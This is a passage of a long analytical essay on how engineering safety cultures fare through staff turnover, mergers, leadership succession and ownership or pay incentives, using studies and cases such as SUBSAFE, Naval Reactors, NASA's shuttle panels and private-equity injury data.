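A culture can survive complete turnover in such a model because the average settles where socialisation balances the inflow of newcomers. In a simplified version, newcomers arrive with a score of 0.3 out of 1, and everyone who stays closes 30 per cent of their remaining gap to 1 each year. The average settles at about 0.81 if a tenth of the staff is new each year, and at about 0.46 if half is new. The founders' own scores don't affect the long-run average.

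This differs from the laboratory groups, whose traditions kept fading, because here management keeps pulling everyone towards the same fixed standard. Without that pull, newcomers learn only from colleagues who have not quite learned the whole habit themselves. The simulation only partly supports the workforce view. It shows how much hiring and turnover matter, but it assumes that management wants the same thing year after year, which may not be true after a succession. Its results also depend on other assumptions that real firms may not meet.

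### Skills that fade between projects

Companies can lose skill even while they keep making the same product. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied how many hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of the 1970s and early 1980s. Manufacturers normally need fewer hours per aircraft as they build more of them. Lockheed's hours fell at first, but rose again after production slowed. Benkard estimated that the company lost almost 40 per cent of its accumulated experience each year, so it had to keep building aircraft to maintain its skill. When Lockheed introduced a new version of the TriStar, only part of the experience with the older one carried over.

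At that rate, a factory that stood idle for five years would keep less than a tenth of its experience. This extrapolates well beyond the conditions behind the estimate, but it suggests why long gaps between projects are dangerous. If an organisation designs a new rocket engine every fifteen years and loses 10 per cent of its staff each year, about a fifth of the staff from one project will still be there for the next. Many of them will have been juniors the first time, and the people who made the hard decisions will have retired. Those who remain will also be out of practice, the problem Johnson had in mind when he insisted that designers keep testing their own aircraft.

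When a new project starts after a long gap, the organisation has to hire quickly, just when few experienced engineers are left to teach the newcomers. Drawings and test reports help, but they seldom record the options that engineers rejected or how close a test came to failing. Junior staff also miss the chance to learn how to object, because a tester who goes ten years with nothing to sign never sees a colleague refuse to sign.

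Benkard measured hours of labour, not how careful the workers were. A workforce that has become slower may still be careful, perhaps more so because it knows it is out of practice. But careful workers can still miss a problem if they lack experience. The test engineer noticed the drifting reading because she had seen hundreds of normal ones, and an equally conscientious beginner might have signed.

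### What happens when two teams merge

A merger can make employees' knowledge less useful even if everyone stays, because much of that knowledge works only among people who share it. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, reproduced this on a small scale in the laboratory with students at Caltech and Carnegie Mellon.

Each "firm" was a pair of students with the same 16 photographs of office scenes. In every round the experimenter showed one student, the manager, eight of the pictures in a certain order. The manager described them, and the other student, the employee, had to pick them out in the same order. The two swapped roles each round. Each student earned a dollar per round, less a third of a cent for every second the round took.

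At first the descriptions were long. One pair began by describing two men and a woman looking at computers with charts on them, and mentioned the ties and the woman's hair. After several rounds they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". One pair named a picture after a professor whose class they were both taking. The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

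Weber and Camerer then merged the two-student firms two at a time, choosing at random which firm took over the other. A student from the acquiring firm became the permanent manager and described the pictures to two employees at once, the old partner and one student from the acquired firm. The fourth student took no further part.

In the first round after the merger, the average time jumped to 130 seconds. It averaged 111 seconds over the first five rounds, compared with 52 in the last five before the merger, and it rose in all 11 sessions. Both the old partner and the newcomer slowed down, taking 114 and 146 seconds respectively in the first merged round. Five groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs, so the extra person did not cause the slowdown. The merged firms recovered, averaging 61 seconds over the last five rounds. They also needed three people instead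 of four, and once Weber and Camerer allowed for that saving, the merged firms were ahead from the sixth round on.

The students underestimated how long the merged rounds would take. Before the merger they had the full record of both firms' times, and they knew that whoever dropped out would earn up to $10 for an accurate forecast. On average they predicted 69 seconds, but the rounds took 86. Of the 43 forecasts, 33 were too optimistic.

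After the mergers, participants tended to blame each other. Employees from the acquired firms, the newcomers, rated their old manager's ability at 6.7 out of 9 and their new manager's at 4.8. The acquiring firms' employees rated their manager at 7.3 and the newcomer at 6.2. Managers also rated newcomers lower than the employees they already had, though that difference could be chance. Yet managers and the acquiring firms' employees agreed that the newcomer had the harder job. In one session, the manager kept describing a picture by its coffee mugs. The newcomer, whose old firm had called it "cupboard in back", asked whether there was a cupboard. The manager snapped, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!", although the picture did show a cupboard.

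The experiment probably understates the friction in a real merger, because the students had no jobs to protect and were divided only by a set of nicknames. It may overstate the friction in other ways, since real companies can hold meetings before they start work. Several students asked for a few minutes to talk first. A management consultant told Weber and Camerer that he preferred to give people from both sides a new task, where neither side could rely on its old way of working.

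Temporary confusion costs a picture-matching firm a few cents, but a company that makes dangerous equipment can have an accident before the confusion clears up. Suppose the valve company merges with a rival, and both use the word "watch" for a reading that has started to drift. At one company it means nobody ships the valve until someone has explained the drift, while at the other it means someone should check the reading again next month. Each side thinks it has given a clear warning. The Snorre A platform had a blowout less than two years after its last change of operator.

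Misplaced blame can then make the damage permanent, because a manager who thinks the newcomers are incompetent will let them go when more practice together would have solved the problem. Weber and Camerer cite earlier research by Walsh and Ellwood, who found that the high turnover of managers in acquired firms was unrelated to poor results before the takeover. They also describe the 1998 merger of Daimler-Benz and Chrysler, after which many of Chrysler's key executives and engineers left. Chrysler, which had a looser style than its German partner, had been the most profitable American carmaker but was soon losing money. Weber and Camerer mostly blame the clash of cultures, though a single case can't rule out other causes.

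Larger samples give less negative results. *Do Cultural Differences Matter in Mergers and Acquisitions?* pools 46 studies covering 10,710 mergers and acquisitions. Cultural differences affected how well the firms integrated, whether they achieved the gains they hoped for, and what shareholders earned, sometimes in opposite directions. The effects also depended on how closely related the businesses were, which aspects of culture differed, and how the researchers designed their studies. Some scholars argue that differences can help because each side can learn from the other.

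None of those outcomes is safety, and a smooth merger is not always good for safety. In Harrison and Carroll's simulations, two cultures blended faster when the acquirer was much larger than its target and when the merged workforce was shrinking. If the smaller firm was the more careful one, fast blending may mean that its habits disappeared quickly. Friction would at least be a sign that some employees were still defending those habits.

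### Whether safety habits behave like laboratory norms

The participants in these experiments did not care how far a light had moved or what to call a photograph. Safety habits, by contrast, have reasons behind them and people who will defend them. An engineer who has seen a valve burst will tell newcomers about it, and may threaten to resign if a manager drops the test. MacNeil and Sherif accept this point, noting that people hold on to political and religious attitudes for generations, even when circumstances have changed and the attitudes no longer serve them. By that reasoning, the experiments make traditions look more fragile than they are.

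But safety habits also take time and money, unlike the laboratory norms, and in the one experiment that varied effort, people soon dropped the harder way of working. MacNeil and Sherif's definition of an arbitrary norm is also relevant to engineering, because they measure arbitrariness against the conditions that newcomers face. A rule requiring a second signature that made obvious sense after a technician died can look arbitrary to someone hired fifteen years later who has never seen a valve fail. The rule is the same, but it is now further from what newcomers would settle on by themselves. The rule's defenders can close that gap by explaining the reasons for it, as long as enough of them still work there.

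The workforce view is therefore most convincing for mass layoffs, hiring sprees and long gaps between projects, all of which remove the culture's defenders or leave them outnumbered. It explains less well why a company becomes careless while hardly anyone leaves. Low turnover preserves whatever habits a group has, including bad ones. If the valve company's testers have all been there for twenty years and are used to signing off on drifting readings, a newcomer will learn to do the same.

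## The view that rules and reporting lines carry the culture: US Navy reactors and submarines

A new chief executive at the valve company might find the testers signing for drifting readings out of habit. One response is to urge them to take more care. Another is to move them under a head of quality who has no delivery dates to meet, and to forbid anyone to ship a valve until an engineer has explained the drift in writing. People who think rules and reporting lines carry a culture expect the second response to work with almost any staff and to outlast the chief executive who introduced it.

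The best evidence for this view comes from the US Navy. The Naval Reactors organisation runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, and the SUBSAFE programme protects its submarines against flooding. Both have long outlasted their founders and have excellent safety records.

### Changing practices instead of values

*What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change* (Hopkins, 2025) criticises a campaign in which Boeing's chief executive set out new company values and asked every employee to live by them. Hopkins follows Geert Hofstede, who thought that nobody can change adults' values according to a plan, but that managers can change collective practices fairly predictably through structures and systems. Hopkins therefore argues that a company that wants quality should hire enough quality staff, have them report to an executive instead of local business managers, and reward good work. He expects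 the attitudes to follow. Reason (1997) likewise held that a safety culture can be "socially engineered" from its parts, and that conversions after a disaster are often short-lived.

Hopkins describes a reporting system in which employees write down anything that concerns them, without having to decide whether it counts as an incident. Each report goes automatically to the supervisor, a more senior manager and a corporate safety centre whose head reports to the chief executive. The supervisor must answer the employee, and the senior manager and safety centre also receive the answer. The safety centre assesses the risk in every report and checks that managers are dealing with the serious ones.

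Hopkins would have a panel at each site choose the most useful report every three months, and its writer would receive $1,000 or more. There would be no target for the number of reports, since too many would overwhelm the system. Nobody would be punished for making a report or for being named in one.

At the valve company, a manager could still overrule the test engineer, but would have to give reasons that a senior safety manager would read. That might restrain even a manager who did not care about drifting readings. But the scheme depends on the chief executive, who has to introduce it and could later weaken it. Hopkins gives no results from a company that has adopted all of it.

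### Safety as control and feedback

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011), an engineer at MIT, explains more generally why structure matters by treating safety as a problem of control. Engineers decide what must never happen and turn it into a constraint, such as a maximum temperature for a chemical reactor. Managers then make someone at each level responsible for enforcing it. Standards, budgets and instructions pass down the organisation, and test results, audits and problem reports pass up.

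An accident happens when the organisation fails to enforce a constraint. Perhaps nobody was responsible for it, or managers gave the wrong instructions, or staff ignored the right ones. Managers may also have had no reliable way to learn that something was wrong, like the onshore planners before the Snorre A blowout.

Leveson adds that people can control something safely only if they have an accurate picture of it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took an indicator as proof that a valve had moved, when it showed only that the valve had received its signal. Managers make the same mistake if they take a signature on a test report as proof that someone looked at the readings.

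This makes the effect of a succession or merger easier to examine. For each constraint, an investigator can ask who enforced it before the change, who enforces it now, and who would find out if it failed.

### Lessons from high-reliability organisations

Researchers have found similar arrangements in high-reliability organisations. Hopkins quotes two of them, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who observed that most organisations respond weakly to weak signals of trouble, while high-reliability organisations respond strongly. The test engineer's drifting reading is one such signal.

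Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied US Navy aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Anyone who notices a problem is responsible for it until it is solved or someone better able to solve it takes over. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that a junior sailor can stop a landing but cannot approve one that others consider unsafe.

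Dulac and colleagues also doubt how much other organisations can learn from carriers. In peacetime, a carrier's flights are mainly for training, so its officers can cancel them in bad weather with little harm done. Crews also understand their equipment almost completely. A company with impatient customers and a new product has neither advantage. Dulac and colleagues also argue that the usual definition of a high-reliability organisation is too loose, since almost any organisation still in business could have had thousands of disasters that it avoided. They still think other organisations should copy many of the carriers' habits.

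### Naval Reactors after Rickover

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. He personally chose every member of its headquarters staff and every naval officer who entered the programme. If a culture depends on its founder, his retirement in 1982 should have put the programme's culture at risk.

President Reagan responded to Rickover's retirement with Executive Order 12344, which preserved the powers of Rickover's post. The order puts one director in charge of naval nuclear propulsion work in both the Navy and the Department of Energy (Reagan Library, 1982). The director must have a technical background and experience in the field, and needs the president's approval. The term is eight years unless the secretaries of the two departments agree to shorten or extend it.

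A president can normally cancel a predecessor's order, but Congress wrote this one into law, and the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps it in force "until changed by law". The director's long term also matters, because a director who expects to stay eight years will probably have to deal with the results of a hasty decision, and an official who wants faster work cannot simply wait for a more obliging successor.

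*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* (Bowman, 2003), testimony to Congress by Rickover's third successor, gives the fullest account of how later directors used these powers. Bowman still interviewed every candidate and made the final decision. New headquarters engineers took an introductory course lasting several months, then spent two weeks at a working training reactor, six months studying nuclear engineering and three weeks at a shipyard. They then attended seminars for another six months while working.

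Headquarters had only about 380 people, and about 50 there and in the field reported directly to Bowman. He received a copy of every recommended action before it went out, a practice Rickover began in 1949. When engineers disagreed, staff brought him both sides. Staff worked out which solutions were technically acceptable before considering cost and schedule.

Bowman described the culture of the Navy's reactor program to a committee that wanted lessons for NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. By then the Navy's nuclear ships had travelled more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident. That record is impressive, but Bowman was describing a program he ran himself, and he did not say how often a dissenting engineer had changed a decision.

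His figures also suggest that Rickover still had influence in 2003. The section heads averaged more than 25 years in the programme, so a typical one had joined by about 1978, while Rickover was still choosing the staff. Naval Reactors had survived its founder's departure but had yet to lose the people he picked. Most of them will have retired since, while the legal protections remain.

Supporters of the leadership view can point to how much the director decides, and supporters of the workforce view to how long the staff stay. But the law helps to keep both in place by requiring a qualified director and giving the director a say in selecting and training staff. The office may also give a successor some of the authority that Rickover had to win for himself, much as people in Zucker's experiment gave more weight to a stranger's estimates when the stranger had a title.

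Naval Reactors fits Hopkins's advice less well. Bowman rejected the idea of a separate safety department that imposes its oversight on everyone else, and said safety should be "mainstreamed" into every job. He did keep a small group of safety analysts to check that the staff were not coming to accept threats as normal. But the director was responsible for budgets and purchasing as well as reactor safety, much like a Skunk Works manager under Kelly Johnson's first rule. Naval Reactors is better protected than Skunk Works against a bad successor, because the law requires its director to have technical experience and because the staff put recommendations and objections in writing.

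### SUBSAFE after the loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators never established the exact cause. The Navy believes that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that salt water on the electrical equipment shut down the reactor. Ice then probably blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

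The Navy let Thresher sail despite a warning about its pipe joints. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. They found that 14 per cent were substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine.

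The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the sinking to keep the hull watertight and ensure that a submarine can recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactor safety. Leveson thinks this narrow scope made the strict rules easier to accept, because they apply only to the parts that matter most for getting a submarine home.

According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), the Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements, tests and observations that someone can verify. Sullivan was then responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. If nobody recorded the test of a weld, the weld does not count towards certification, however good the welder. When workers open a certified system for repairs, they must sign for the work and document that they have restored the system.

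Three offices share the decisions:

- The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and the quality of the submarine, but can choose only from designs that the technical authority has approved.
- The independent technical authority consists of engineers who set the technical requirements and decide whether to waive them. They do not answer to the programme manager.
- The safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE, carries out audits and can challenge both of the others.

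Any of the three can halt certification until someone resolves the problem. Under such a system, the valve company's test engineer would not have to rely on her own stubbornness, because a manager who wanted to ship the valve would need agreement from two people who did not share the manager's deadline.

SUBSAFE also teaches its staff why its rules exist. Every year its headquarters staff, from apprentices to admirals, watch a film about Thresher and hear a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The trainers remind them that people were dying as the hull collapsed. This helps keep the rules from looking arbitrary to newcomers, a danger that MacNeil and Sherif's experiments suggested.

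Leveson reports a story from Admiral Walt Cantrell about sceptical NASA visitors who picked a crew member at random and asked him about SUBSAFE. The sailor, a second-class machinist's mate, described the programme completely and correctly. Cantrell admired the programme and this was only one sailor, but the story is better evidence than an admiral's description because it concerns someone well outside headquarters.

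### The loss record and the years of complacency

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has lost only one since SUBSAFE began, USS Scorpion in 1968, and that submarine was not certified.

The comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was, because losses had already become less frequent. Leveson's list includes only three between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, about one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about eight submarines from 1963 to 2011, when Leveson's book appeared. It lost one, and luck is unlikely to explain the difference. But submarines changed a great deal over those decades, and the figures include some kinds of losses that SUBSAFE does not try to prevent.

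More direct evidence comes from 2005, when USS San Francisco struck an underwater mountain head-on. One crew member died and the bow was badly damaged, but the submarine did not flood. Its emergency surfacing system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

The loss of Scorpion is weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than it first appears. The Chief of Naval Operations had allowed a shorter overhaul and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections so that the submarine could return to service sooner, but Leveson considers an explosion of one of the submarine's own torpedoes the most likely cause, and Sullivan says SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. The case does show that, within five years of the loss of Thresher, the Navy's most senior officer could set the new rules aside when they became inconvenient.

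Standards later slipped even though the rules were still in force. In 1984 the naval command in charge of SUBSAFE ordered a full review, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the work more urgent. Reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success". People had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements.

Until then, auditors had examined individual submarines but not the organisations that built and maintained them. The Navy began to audit shipyards, contractors and its own headquarters as well. Most members of an audit team now come from other SUBSAFE sites, so they also take ideas back to their own workplaces.

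The Navy did not set up the independent safety and quality office until September 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began, so the office cannot explain the clean record of the first two decades. The rules did not prevent complacency, but they gave reviewers definite requirements to measure it against, and the Navy acted before it lost a certified submarine.

### Thirty-two years of false steel tests

Over the same period, some of SUBSAFE's written evidence was false, and the reviewers did not notice. The Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) describes a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that made steel castings for submarine hulls. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified test results to hide that castings had failed. The Navy required the tests to make sure the steel would not break in events such as a collision.

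Thomas did this from 1985 to 2017. Fox News' *Metallurgist Elaine Thomas pleads guilty to fraud after falsifying steel-test results* reports that at least 240 batches were affected, about half the steel the foundry produced for the Navy. Bradken bought the foundry in 2008, but the fraud continued for nine more years. There was no evidence that Bradken's management knew, according to the Kent Reporter's *Auburn woman pleads guilty to defrauding U.S. government*. Bradken paid $10.9 million to settle the government's claims, and a judge sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in prison.

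False records are a serious problem for the view that rules carry a culture. Under SUBSAFE, even good work needs a record to be accepted, but a false record can make bad work look acceptable. Shipbuilders, local inspectors and Navy headquarters could all check the same certificate without adding much protection, because they all depended on the laboratory that had issued it. In Leveson's terms, the organisation had many layers of control, but they received false information from below.

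The friendly style of SUBSAFE audits may have made the fraud harder to detect. Auditors start by assuming that a site complies with the rules, and work with its staff to find improvements. This probably encourages people to admit honest mistakes, but it is a poor way to catch deliberate fraud. Having a second laboratory test a few castings at random would have been a better check than requiring another signature. Any repeat testing the Navy and its contractors did failed to expose the fraud for more than three decades.

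No certified submarine sank in those years, presumably because the designs left some margin for weak steel. Fox News reported that the Navy still had to spend $14 million and put in 50,000 hours of engineering work to assess the parts. San Francisco's survival in 2005 is little evidence that these castings were sound, because the 26-year-old submarine's hull was built before the fraud began. A leading supplier was breaking the rules while no certified submarines were lost, so the absence of losses cannot show that suppliers are following the rules.

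### Whether the rules would work elsewhere

The Navy writes SUBSAFE's requirements, buys the submarines and sends its own sailors to sea in them. A shipyard that dislikes the rules cannot sell the submarine to a less demanding buyer. Leveson argues that most of the principles could work in private industry, since private contractors already do much of the Navy's work and meet its requirements. But those contractors have a customer that insists on the rules and pays for them. A company that adopted similar rules on its own might lose orders to a rival that skipped them, and its next chief executive could then abolish them to save money.

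Dulac and colleagues note that the Navy in peacetime can also keep an unsafe submarine in port for a long time. NASA has more trouble delaying a launch when Congress and the rest of the space programme are waiting for it. The power to stop work is much more useful in an organisation that can accept the delay.

Certification by evidence also requires engineers to know what to measure. They know how to test a weld, but NASA's engineers spent two decades trying to understand why foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank. A rule that demanded complete evidence would have grounded the shuttle, which, according to Dulac and colleagues, was flying with over 3,000 waivers for critical parts whose problems nobody had fully resolved.

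The Navy changed SUBSAFE's original certification requirements 37 times in the first 11 years, and later adapted the programme to submarines with electronic steering controls. Such rules can evidently keep up with technology that changes over years, but they would be harder to apply to a product that changes every few months, when engineers have not yet agreed which tests matter.

SUBSAFE's narrow scope lets the safety office be strict without objecting to everything, but it leaves other dangers, such as the torpedo that may have sunk Scorpion, to other programmes. An organisation that wants to copy SUBSAFE first has to identify the few failures it must never allow. That may be simple for the valve company, but it is much harder when a product can do damage in ways its makers have not imagined.

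### How an independent office loses its power

A successor can weaken an independent office without abolishing it. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* (Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, 2004) describes how this happened to a NASA panel that reviewed space shuttle hazards. When NASA created the panel in 1981, its chair and members came from the shuttle's safety organisations.

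According to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, the panel kept its title but lost its essence as the shuttle programme took it over. The programme first asked to send some people to the panel as advisers. After a few years they became members, and later they began to lead. By 2000 the programme office had taken responsibility for the panel and supplied its chair, against NASA's own rules, and its representatives outnumbered the safety engineers. The panel could review only problems outside past experience, so it could not review the foam, which NASA had classified as familiar. Someone also proposed taking away the safety engineers' votes, but dropped the idea after an uproar.

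Most of these steps probably seemed reasonable to the people who took them, since programme engineers knew the hardware well. But together the steps gave control of the panel to the people whose decisions it was supposed to question.

Money can have the same effect. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's safety offices still depended on other programmes and centres for funding, even though the agency had reorganised them after Challenger. A safety office that has to ask a programme manager for its budget is not independent in practice, even if the organisation chart shows it as separate.

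An office also needs people who know when to object. Sullivan told Congress that his command had hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998, for a net gain of only 300. He feared that further staff cuts would soon leave the command unable to oversee submarine construction and maintenance properly. The cuts would have left the technical authority with the same formal powers but fewer engineers able to spot a bad design.

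After the Columbia accident, NASA set up its own independent technical authority, modelled partly on the Navy's. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes a computer simulation used to explore how that authority might fail. The researchers ran the model 200 times, varying features of the authority by up to 30 per cent. In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others, its credibility rose quickly and then collapsed. Accidents became frequent, and the overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

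Even in the successful runs, the authority slowly became less effective. As accidents grew rare, managers came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere. The proportion of successful runs depends on the model's assumptions, so it does not predict how likely a real organisation is to succeed. The simulation is more useful for showing which warnings might come early enough to help.

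A growing number of waivers was a late warning, because it became obvious only when risk was already rising fast. The number of problems awaiting investigation was an earlier warning. Dulac and colleagues thought one of the most promising signs was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, because employees know which jobs carry influence. At the valve company, a new head of quality could learn a lot from who applied for the last vacancy in the test department.

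## The view that owners and pay decide: evidence on profit pressure and safety

People who think owners and pay decide whether an engineering culture survives believe that owners' control of budgets matters more than the organisation chart. Even a head of quality with no delivery dates to meet needs a budget, and the owners ultimately decide how much profit to give up for it.

Their argument starts from a company's accounts. The valve company's finance staff know exactly what a third test engineer costs, but nobody can say what the engineer's work is worth, because its benefit is preventing a valve from bursting, perhaps ten years from now. Boards tend to pay managers for this year's profit or for the share price over the next few years. A manager who cuts the test department therefore gains soon, and will probably have moved on before anyone knows whether the cut was a mistake.

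It follows that a new owner or bonus plan can change what engineers spend their time on while the company's stated values stay the same. Critics of Boeing's share buybacks and executive pay have this effect in mind. For example, a test engineer who has to test 60 valves in a week instead of 40 may ignore a drifting reading without anyone telling her to.

The argument depends on the harm coming well after the savings. If a customer returns a bad valve next month, cutting tests costs money this year, and even an owner who cares only about profit might hire the third engineer.

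### Stock options, founders and successors

A stock option lets its holder buy a share later at a price agreed now. Suppose the valve company's shares trade at $100, and a shortcut in testing has a 90 per cent chance of raising the price to $105 and a 10 per cent chance of causing a recall that cuts it to $40. A shareholder loses $1.50 per share on average. A chief executive with an option to buy one share at $100 gains $4.50 on average, because the option pays $5 if the price rises and the executive loses nothing if it falls.

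Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak looked for this effect among 386 chief executives of listed companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. For 2004 to 2011, they compared the share of each executive's pay that came as options over two years with the company's product recalls in the following year (Gilroy 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*). Companies whose chief executives received a larger share of their pay in options tended to have more recalls. The companies made food, drink or medical devices (NC State ERM Initiative, *Throwing Caution to the Wind*), so they faced similar rules.

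The link does not prove that options caused the recalls. Boards may grant more options when they want a bolder strategy, and that strategy could lead to recalls however they pay the chief executive. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of carelessness, since a very careless company might leave a faulty product on the shelves.

The link between pay and product safety was strongest for chief executives who were new to the job, while founders were "more or less immune". A board that keeps the same pay plan through a succession could therefore find that the plan starts to affect product safety only after the founder leaves. Adam Wowak suggested to Gilroy that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Founders also often own many shares outright, so they lose money when a gamble fails. If that explains their immunity, a board could get some of the same effect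 by paying the successor in shares that must be held for several years.

A newer and much larger study, by Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024), covers 1,916 US firms between 2000 and 2018. The researchers measured how much each chief executive stood to gain from a more volatile share price. An increase of one standard deviation in that incentive was associated with 6.7 per cent more violations of labour and safety law and 5.5 per cent higher penalties, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (2020), the researchers also reported that after a 2005 accounting rule made companies count share options as an expense, boards granted fewer of them and violations became less frequent and less severe.

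The rule also applied to options for ordinary employees, which makes it a less clean experiment than it looks. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (2025) uses the same rule to argue that those options reduce injuries by encouraging employees to stay and cooperate. Each study has to separate the effect it measures from that of the other, simultaneous change. If both are right, the effect of options on safety depends on who holds them, since a chief executive who approves a faster production line does not work beside it.

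### Quarterly forecasts and private equity

Stock market analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses them. In 2004 eBay missed its fourth-quarter forecast by a cent a share, and its share price fell 22 per cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether managers put workers at risk to avoid missing forecasts.

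The two researchers combined company accounts with injury records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had collected from individual factories, shops and other sites. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from 868 firms, according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), MEC&F Expert Engineers' repost of an article by the researchers. Firms that met or just beat their earnings forecasts had injury rates about 12 per cent higher than other firms. OHS Insider expresses the difference as one worker in 24 injured, compared with one in 27.

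Firms that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than firms that narrowly met them. This makes the result more convincing, because if bad business conditions explained the injuries, the firms that missed should have had the most. Among the firms that narrowly met their forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each worker was producing more. Still, Caskey and Ozel could not observe managers' decisions, and a rush of orders could help a firm meet its forecast while also exhausting its workers.

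The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at firms with many government contracts. Caskey and Ozel explain in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that managers find the consequences of injuries harder to overlook in all three settings. Governments, for instance, often restrict bids from firms with poor safety records.

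*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries and discuss safety more when they present their results. Outside attention may help safety in general, even though managers are tempted to rush when a target is just within reach.

If such targets do harm, a company might become safer by leaving the stock market. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that workplaces did become safer after private equity firms took listed companies private. These firms usually borrow heavily to buy a company and aim to resell it at a profit, so critics expect them to defer maintenance and cut training.

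A study of private equity buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007 compared injury rates in the four years before and after each buyout. It matched each site with up to five others of similar size in the same industry that private equity had not bought. Yearly injuries per 100 employees fell by 0.74 to 1.00 more at the bought sites than at the matched sites, or 11 to 15 per cent of the earlier rate. The fall began in the second year, which makes sense if new owners need time to change how people work.

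Cohn and colleagues also checked surprise inspections by OSHA, because managers might have been reporting a smaller share of injuries. The chance that an inspector would find a serious violation fell by 22 to 29 per cent relative to its earlier level. Layoffs do not explain the improvement. Employment at the sites fell by about 13 per cent, but the cuts were deeper at sites that already had few injuries, probably because many of the lost jobs were in administration.

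After buyouts, injuries fell most at companies that had shown signs of short-term pressure, such as shareholders who traded often and accounting that made current profits look better. A former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, adding that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Executives have an obvious reason to describe their own deals favorably. But in a small sample of buyouts of companies that were already private, injuries did not fall, which is what one would expect if the benefit came from escaping the stock market. Injuries fell less when buyouts involved more debt.

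The improvement was also smaller where the chief executive changed, so it did not depend on bringing in a new leader. These results are evidence against the fear that private equity makes workplaces more dangerous, but they are consistent with the view that owners matter, since the change of owners seems to have made the sites safer.

### Reactors that lose money when they stop

Caskey and Ozel left out regulated industries, where the pressures can be different. Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the buyers sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

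Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at those they kept. This removes trends that affected the whole industry. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also generated more electricity, so their new owners had not made them safer by running them less.

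Hausman suggests that safety was in the owners' financial interest. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money every day it stands idle. A malfunction that shuts it down costs far more than the repair, so good maintenance is profitable. Experience is another possible explanation. Davis and Wolfram (2011) point out in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that most utilities had owned only one or two reactors. The sales brought many reactors under fewer owners, and a company that runs a dozen can move its best people to the one in trouble.

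The improvement may also be smaller than Hausman estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in the data and method. The effect shrank, and without the data from 2008 and 2009 it was no longer statistically significant. Hausman published a reply. They disagree about whether safety improved or stayed much the same, but neither found the decline that the policymakers feared.

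The sales might have gone worse elsewhere. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) found that the effect of such reforms on reactor reliability varied widely around the world, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers studying deregulated airlines, railways and British nuclear plants found no widespread safety lapses, but they warned that rapid restructuring and staff changes could damage a safety culture.

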